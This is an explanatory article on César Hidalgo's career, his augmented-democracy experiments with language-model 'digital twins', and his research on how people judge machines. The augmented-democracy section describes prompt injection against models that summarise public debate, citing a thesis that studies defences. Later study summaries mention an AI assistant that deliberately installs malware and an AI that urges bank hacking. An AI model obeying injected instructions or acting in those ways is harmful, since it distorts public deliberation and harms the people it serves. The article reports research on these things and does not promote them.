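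Datawheel has brought Hidalgo's methods to officials who don't read physics journals. It also gives him a commercial interest in those methods. He develops measures of economic complexity, argues that governments should use them and helps run a company that sells tools built on them.

### Leaving MIT

Hidalgo was an associate professor without tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after a long review. In 2022 he wrote on Twitter that MIT had denied him tenure in 2018 without giving a reason, and he described his search for answers. He later discussed the episode with Marton Ramaciotti in *César Hidalgo, físico chileno, tras su desahogo en redes sociales*, an interview for the Chilean magazine *The Clinic*, and said that he had held a prestigious position at MIT but had not been very happy there. In 2019 he had already described being excluded at the Media Lab,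 though he also credited the lab with teaching him to make products.

All of this comes from Hidalgo. MIT does not appear to have responded publicly, and universities rarely discuss individual tenure cases. In the year of the decision, he won the Lagrange Prize, which the ISI Foundation in Turin awards for research on complex systems. The prize shows that specialists in his field valued his work, but not what MIT's reviewers thought of it.

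Professors who are refused tenure normally have to leave, so the decision is enough to explain why he left MIT. Timing probably helped draw him to Toulouse, where ANITI was new in 2019 and had French state money for research chairs.

### Toulouse and Budapest

Hidalgo's chair had the title "Augmented Society". On its page about the chair, ANITI lists three questions:

- Can AI improve our understanding of society?
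- Can AI make possible "augmented forms of civic participation"?
- How do people perceive AI?

He had been working on the first of these for years at MIT, using AI and other kinds of data analysis. The question about participation came from a talk he had given in 2018, and the one about perception led to *How Humans Judge Machines*. The chair let him continue this work with AI at its centre.

He also kept the research group going as the Center for Collective Learning. It is part of the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse (IAST), at the Toulouse School of Economics, where he became a full professor in 2024. In January 2023, Corvinus University of Budapest opened a second office of the centre with a five-year European Union grant, called an ERA Chair. The grant required the university to appoint a permanent director in Budapest by the end of the third year. Johannes Wachs, who studies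 the digital economy, took over as director in February 2026, according to the university's *New Director of the Center for Collective Learning (CCL) at Corvinus* (2026). Hidalgo still holds the ERA Chair and helps set the research direction.

In late 2026, then, his posts are:

- tenured professor at the Toulouse School of Economics
- director of the Center for Collective Learning as a whole, with Wachs in charge of the Budapest office
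- holder of the ERA Chair at Corvinus
- honorary professor at the University of Manchester
- co-chief executive of Datawheel

*Cesar A. Hidalgo*, his entry in RePEc's directory of economists, lists his affiliation as 70 percent Toulouse and 30 percent Budapest. Many older biographies are out of date. IAST's *César Hidalgo* and Data USA's *Team* page still list him as a visiting professor at Harvard and connect him with ANITI, although the visiting post and his ANITI chair ended in 2023.

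### Augmented democracy

In his 2018 TED talk, "A bold idea to replace politicians", Hidalgo proposed that each citizen could have a software agent, or "digital twin", that learns the person's preferences and takes part in some decisions on their behalf. He calls this augmented democracy.

The idea starts from a problem with elections. Few people have time to study every law, so they choose a representative to do it for them. But a voter who likes a candidate's health policy and dislikes their tax policy has to take both or neither. If an agent could estimate what its owner thinks of each proposal, citizens could have a say on single issues without studying all of them.

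This differs from electing an AI as a politician, which has been tried in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo. A candidate for mayor who promised to let an AI run the city received 4,013 votes there in 2018, but an "AI Mayor" got only 516 in 2022. Hidalgo instead wants every citizen to own and control an agent. On the podcast Meyerside Chats in 2023, he suggested trying these agents first where little is at stake.

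An agent needs examples of what people prefer. During the 2022 presidential elections, Hidalgo and his colleagues ran two online experiments, MonProgramme2022 in France and Brazucracia in Brazil. In Brazucracia, volunteers saw two proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, an average of about 33 each, or about 1.5 percent of the 2,211 possible pairs.

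Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could fill in the rest. They turned each choice made by half the participants into a short text giving the person's age, sex, education, location and political views, the two proposals, and the one the person picked. They wrote each text twice, once with the proposals in each order, because language models can favour whichever option comes first. They then trained six models further on these texts and had them predict the other half's choices.

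The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, and several others were right about 70 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The team compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, one for each model and each combination of a participant's politics and a candidate's programme. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, for instance, every model was right at least 80 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the rule.

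So the models learned something beyond party loyalty, but not in every case. The bundle rule did better in three comparisons, all involving left-wing participants who had chosen a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme. Those are the cases where one would most want an agent to detect that its owner disagrees with their own side. At 76.7 percent accuracy, an agent voting on twenty proposals would get about five wrong. The models in this test also had no data on earlier choices by the people whose answers they predicted, only on the choices of people of similar age, education and politics, so they were not yet personal agents.

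The models did better at estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño and colleagues scored each proposal by its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it won. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times participants chose proposal $i$ over proposal $j$, then:

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

They took a random 5 percent of the participants, about 13 people, and checked how closely the win rates in this sample matched those of all 267. The $R^2$, which would be 100 percent for a perfect match, was about 30 percent. When a model trained on the sample added predictions for other participants, the $R^2$ rose to about 75 percent. With a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, because a larger sample is already fairly accurate. In another test, they also gave the models some of each person's own choices, and the improvement was even greater.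 These results describe the 267 volunteers, more of whom were left-wing than conservative, and not Brazilians in general.

The main objection is that if millions of agents run on the same language model, the company or government behind it could influence millions of votes. Hidalgo and his co-authors reply that hundreds of models compete with one another, so people can switch if they distrust one. They admit that no way of funding or governing a model eliminates the risk of manipulation, and they want rules on open code and open data.

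Their reply is only partly convincing. People can switch only if they notice that something is wrong, and an agent is meant to spare them from checking every proposal. Switching also doesn't help with faults that all the models share. All six predicted left-wing participants more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one, even when the team trained them on equal numbers from each group. The team concluded that language models were "not ready for deployment in full-fledged augmented democracy systems". Models have improved a great deal since then and may now predict choices better, but greater accuracy would not settle who controls them.

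Outsiders could also interfere through *prompt injection*, by wording a contribution to a debate so that it acts as a hidden instruction to the model summarising it. This could amplify one opinion or suppress another. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Toulouse by the Brazilian study's lead author, tests such attacks on material from a 2023 British experiment in public deliberation. It finds that the attacks work less well when models reason before answering. Another chapter extends digital twins from citizens to political parties, using the records of Swiss members of parliament.

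In November 2024 the European Research Council awarded over €9.8 million to Hidalgo, the computer scientists Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss, and the political scientist Maija Setälä for Advancing Digital Democratic Innovation (ADDI), a project that runs from May 2025 to June 2030. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *ADDI* page, the team will build open-source platforms for public debate and participation and test them in randomised trials, comparing groups that use a platform with groups that do not. It will also work on how to combine people's preferences when each person has judged only some of the options, as in Brazil. This plan is more cautious than the one in the TED talk, and its stated aims do not include agents that vote for citizens.

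## How did he come to study people's judgments of AI, and what did he find?

Hidalgo has told one story from his MIT years about people's habit of moralising, but he does not say it led him to study judgments of machines. Otherwise, the best evidence of how he came to the subject is his projects and their dates.

### From street photographs to moral judgments

Hidalgo's early work mostly used records of what people did, such as phone calls and exports. His MIT group collected people's opinions through Place Pulse, a website that showed volunteers pairs of street photographs and asked, for example, which place looked safer. The group used many of these choices to calculate a score for each street. Nikhil Naik, Hidalgo and two colleagues then used the scores to train Streetscore, a program that estimates from a photograph how safe people would think a street looks. It could rate streets in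 cities where no volunteer had voted.

Hidalgo wrote about AI itself in a short essay for Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. The 2015 question was about machines that think. In *Machines Don't Think, But Neither Do People*, Hidalgo (2015) answered that a person born alone in empty space would have nothing to think about, and neither would a computer without input. He described "little" thinking as what a single person or machine does, using genes, language or hardware that came from elsewhere, and "large" thinking as what the whole system of people and objects does. This view is close to his idea of collective learning. He treated people and machines as the same kind of unit, but did not discuss blame or morality.

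Hidalgo tells the story about moralising in *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, an article he wrote for Scientific American after the book came out. Henry Lieberman, a computer scientist at MIT, had been collecting statements of common sense, such as "water is wet", because computers lacked such knowledge. He showed Hidalgo a chart of the words in them, made with principal component analysis, a method that finds the axes along which data vary most. Hidalgo already used a similar calculation to rank economies. Lieberman asked him to guess the main axis. Hidalgo guessed big or small, then live or dead, but the axis ran from good to bad. He took this as evidence that people moralise about nearly everything, including the weather and their socks.

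Two social psychologists, Diana Orghian and Filipa de Almeida, collected the data and brought most of the skills for running experiments. All five authors designed the experiments, and Hidalgo did the analysis and wrote the text. MIT's ethics board approved the project under a protocol whose number begins with 1901, which probably means January 2019. ANITI, which gave Hidalgo his chair in Toulouse in 2019, supported the book, so he most likely began the work at MIT and continued it in Toulouse.

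Of Hidalgo's earlier research, Streetscore is the most similar to his study of how people judge AI. In both projects he gathered people's opinions and built a model to predict them. He opens the book's main statistical chapter by asking readers to imagine a machine that mimics human moral judgment. The two projects are probably connected, but this inference rests on the similarity of their methods.

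### How the experiments worked

For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues recruited 5,904 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to a human or a machine group. Each person read seven or eight of more than 80 short scenarios. The two groups read the same texts, except that one had a driver, a politician or a manager where the other had a robot or an algorithm. Between 150 and 200 people rated each version. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference between the average ratings must come from the change of actor.

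Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. In most scenarios they also rated how much they liked the actor and said whether they would replace it. To catch people who were not reading, the team included a long question about automation with a hidden instruction to pick the third option and type the word "algorithm".

In a separate exercise to sort the scenarios by moral theme, people chose the four words from a list of twenty that best described each one. The words stood for the five dimensions of morality proposed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For a story in which an excavator digs through an unmarked grave, about 40 percent of the chosen words were about purity.

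In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can save half the town for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50 percent chance of success. Either choice saves 5,000 people on average. Different participants read different endings, and judgments of the politician and the algorithm differed most when they took the risk.

If the evacuation failed, people rated the politician's decision as slightly right and the algorithm's as slightly wrong. On a scale from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), the politician scored below the neutral midpoint of 0.5 and the algorithm scored between 0.5 and 0.65. People also thought the algorithm had done more harm, although the death toll was the same. If the evacuation succeeded, the politician got more credit. When the politician or algorithm chose to save half the town, people judged the two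 about equally. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a politician who fails as someone who tried to do the right thing, and an algorithm that fails as a defective system. This explanation fits the ratings, but nobody asked participants for their reasons.

### The moral functions

To look for a pattern across scenarios, Hidalgo used more than 27,000 individual responses to fit two "moral functions", one for human actions and one for machine actions. Each predicts wrongness $W$ from perceived harm $H$ and perceived intention $I$:

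$$W = B_1H + B_2I + B_3HI + \eta + \epsilon$$

The term $\eta$ allows for some people being harsher judges than others, and $\epsilon$ is what the model leaves unexplained. These are the coefficients before the adjustment for harsher judges, which changes them only a little:

| Who acted | Harm ($B_1$) | Intention ($B_2$) | Harm × intention ($B_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
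| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

The effect of harm on wrongness is $B_1 + B_3I$, where $I$ is how intentional the act seems. For a near-accident, with an intention of 0.1, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.375 to the wrongness of a machine's action and only 0.233 to that of a human's. With an intention of 0.9, the same change adds 0.618 for the machine and 0.644 for the human. People therefore hold harm against a machine even when it looks accidental, but against a human mainly when it looks deliberate.

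The negative coefficients for intention mean that people think better of a harmless act when it is deliberate, which makes sense because some of the scenarios describe good deeds.

Hidalgo sums this up as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". In the *Scientific American* article, he goes further and says that people apply a consequentialist moral philosophy, based on results, to machines, and one closer to Kant's, based on the principle behind an act, to humans. He argues that if people simply preferred humans, one function would always be a fixed distance above the other.

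Hidalgo and colleagues say that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, but they call this principle a simplification, and their data support a weaker claim. Harm alone explained more than 40 percent of the variation in how wrong people judged actions to be, for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained at most 2 percent. People give intention more weight when judging humans, but it also matters for machines, since the term combining intention and harm is statistically significant for both.

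They also acknowledge that changing the actor changes how much harm and intention people see, so these ratings are partly results of the experiment and not independent causes of the verdict. They call it a "heroic assumption" to include them in the model anyway. The functions are best read as describing which ratings go together.

People also saw intention differently in humans and machines. They tended to rate a human's act as either clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, while their ratings for machines stayed nearer the middle. In the book's four road accidents, where a pedestrian or dog runs out or a tree falls, people saw slightly more intention in a self-driving car than in a human driver. They excuse the driver completely but not the car, which helps explain why they judge machines harshly in accidents.

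### Where humans come off worse

The gap narrows or reverses when a scenario is about fairness. In one scenario, an audit finds that a university's new recruiter, either a person or an algorithm, is biased against minority applicants. People judged the human as more harmful and less moral, most clearly when the victims were African American or Hispanic. They also judged a human songwriter who plagiarised lesser-known artists more harshly than an AI songwriter that did the same. Most of these differences are small. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute them mainly to intention, because people assume that a biased manager discriminates on purpose. Even so, participants did not want to replace the biased humans with machines.

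People also judged a human cleaner who mopped a bathroom with an old national flag more harshly than a robot that did the same, though this case was about respect for a national symbol.

The experiments on jobs were set up differently, comparing several reasons why local workers might lose their jobs, including automation, temporary foreign workers, offshoring and younger staff. People usually objected least to automation. The difference was large for truck drivers, smaller for nuclear technicians and absent for teachers, where people disliked both robots and foreign replacements. The authors suggest that people may see automation as inevitable or as progress, or may be reacting to foreigners. Because these experiments compared business decisions, they do not show that people forgive a machine for something they would blame a human for.

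When an advertisement caused outrage, people also put more of the responsibility on the company if an AI had designed the ad than if a human employee had. A manager who hands work to an AI may therefore find it harder to pass on the blame.

### Limits and the trolley problem

These findings all come from written stories, and people might react differently to a real robot, or to an accident that hurt someone they know. Hidalgo and colleagues reply that stories let them test far more situations on far more people, and that most of us will encounter robots mainly through news and social media. This is a good defence for judgments of distant events, but a weaker one for judgments of machines that people use every day.

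The authors also acknowledge that their results cannot be generalized to other countries or periods. To support recruiting participants online, they cite research in which Mechanical Turk samples represented Americans about as well as commercial pollsters' samples did.

In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues described a runaway train in a mine, which a repairman or a robot could divert so that it killed one miner instead of four. People blamed the human for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. The book's introduction uses this result to illustrate how differently people judge humans and machines, but a footnote adds that when Hidalgo and his coauthors repeated the study with 200 people, they found only a slight effect that was not statistically significant.

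The appendix gives figures for 711 people, about half of whom read the original version. Of those, 31 percent thought the human did wrong by diverting the train, and 31 percent thought he did wrong by not diverting it. For the robot the figures were 21 and 27 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers did find a difference when they changed the story. When the lone miner was the repairman's father, 39 percent thought it wrong to sacrifice him and 20 percent thought it wrong not to. There was no such gap for a robot and the person who built it. But a robot's builder is not much like a father, so the result may reflect what people expect of sons more than how they judge machines.

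### Later tests

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) looked for a reason behind the pattern. They tested two features of the mind that people might see in a machine: *agency*, the ability to plan and act, and *experience*, the ability to feel. Their 625 British participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. They then rated what Alice did in nine scenarios, eight of them from the book.

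People again gave more weight to harm when judging machines than when judging humans (coefficients of 0.334 and 0.204), and less weight to intention (0.216 and 0.372). This supports the book's main result in a second country, though the differences within individual scenarios were mostly smaller. When people saw more agency in a machine, they judged it more as they would a human, but seeing more capacity to feel did not have this effect.

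If that is right, the asymmetry should shrink as people come to see AI systems as able to plan and act. The book's scenarios involved weak AI, its term for AI that works only in a narrow set of tasks. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, and they still saw low to moderate agency and little capacity for experience in AI. The ratings also varied among the kinds of AI, so a single function for all machines may be too simple.

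Newer studies of wrongdoing have mixed results. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) described an assistant that deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In their first experiment, with 720 people, participants judged a chatbot more harshly than a human assistant. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and was described simply as "an AI" or "a human", and participants judged the AI less harshly. Because the act was harmful and deliberate, Hidalgo's functions predict the second result but not the first. The second experiment also found that one AI's misconduct lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, while one human's misconduct did not affect their opinion of humanity.

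*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment in which an AI tells a human either to make money by hacking bank accounts or just to make money, and the human decides to hack. Participants saw the human as more of a cause and more to blame than the AI. This fits the book's finding for deliberate harm, though the human was also the one who did the hacking.

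An earlier study is harder to reconcile with Hidalgo's principle that people judge machines by outcomes. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people, in which the harmfulness of an AI's decision had little or no effect on how much people blamed the AI. Their blame depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Both findings can hold, because someone can think an AI's decision was very wrong and blame its designers or users instead. Hidalgo's principle therefore applies to how wrong an act seems, but may not extend to blame.

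Manh-Tung Ho, who reviewed the book in *Science & Technology Studies*, mostly praised it but asked for more attention to culture. He expects Americans to distrust government uses of AI more than people in East Asia would. The British follow-up does little to address his concern, because Britain is culturally close to the United States.

### His views on AI

Hidalgo and his co-authors describe the book as "strictly positive", meaning it describes how people judge machines, not how they should. But Ho thinks its practical lesson is that people who want the benefits of AI should rely less on intention when they judge. The experiments alone cannot justify that advice, because whether to forgive a machine for an accident depends partly on how often it has accidents compared with a human, and participants were not told this.

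Hidalgo worries that people may reject machines that would make them better off. The book gives the example of a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors, but which people may reject because they react more strongly to its mistakes. The authors also see a danger in the opposite bias, since people who are too fond of machines may adopt harmful ones and notice the damage late.

In a World Economic Forum essay, *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, Hidalgo applied this to transparency. He cited experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm more after seeing it make errors, even though it was more accurate overall. He still thinks machines should be transparent, but warns that seeing every error could turn people against a machine that is an improvement. In an interview with City Journal, he complained that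 "reactionary positions" dominated online discussion of algorithms. He added that he was not asking people to judge humans and machines equally, only to understand why they don't.

He is sceptical of the larger claims about AI, both hopeful and fearful. In October 2024 he told the Budapest University of Technology and Economics (BME), in *We have to wait for the AI bubble to deflate* (2024), that the existential risk was "blown out of proportion". He also thought AI was less useful than some people with business interests pretended, and that progress would resume only once the bubble had deflated. Contrary to that forecast, AI systems have improved enormously since then without such a pause.

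In the same interview he called alignment, the problem of making AI act on the right principles, "eternally open". Someone has to decide whether AI should follow the principles of a leader or of the population. If it is the population, someone also has to estimate what people want and combine their answers when they disagree. He works on much the same problems in his research on digital democracy. He expects alignment to improve steadily but not to be completely solved.
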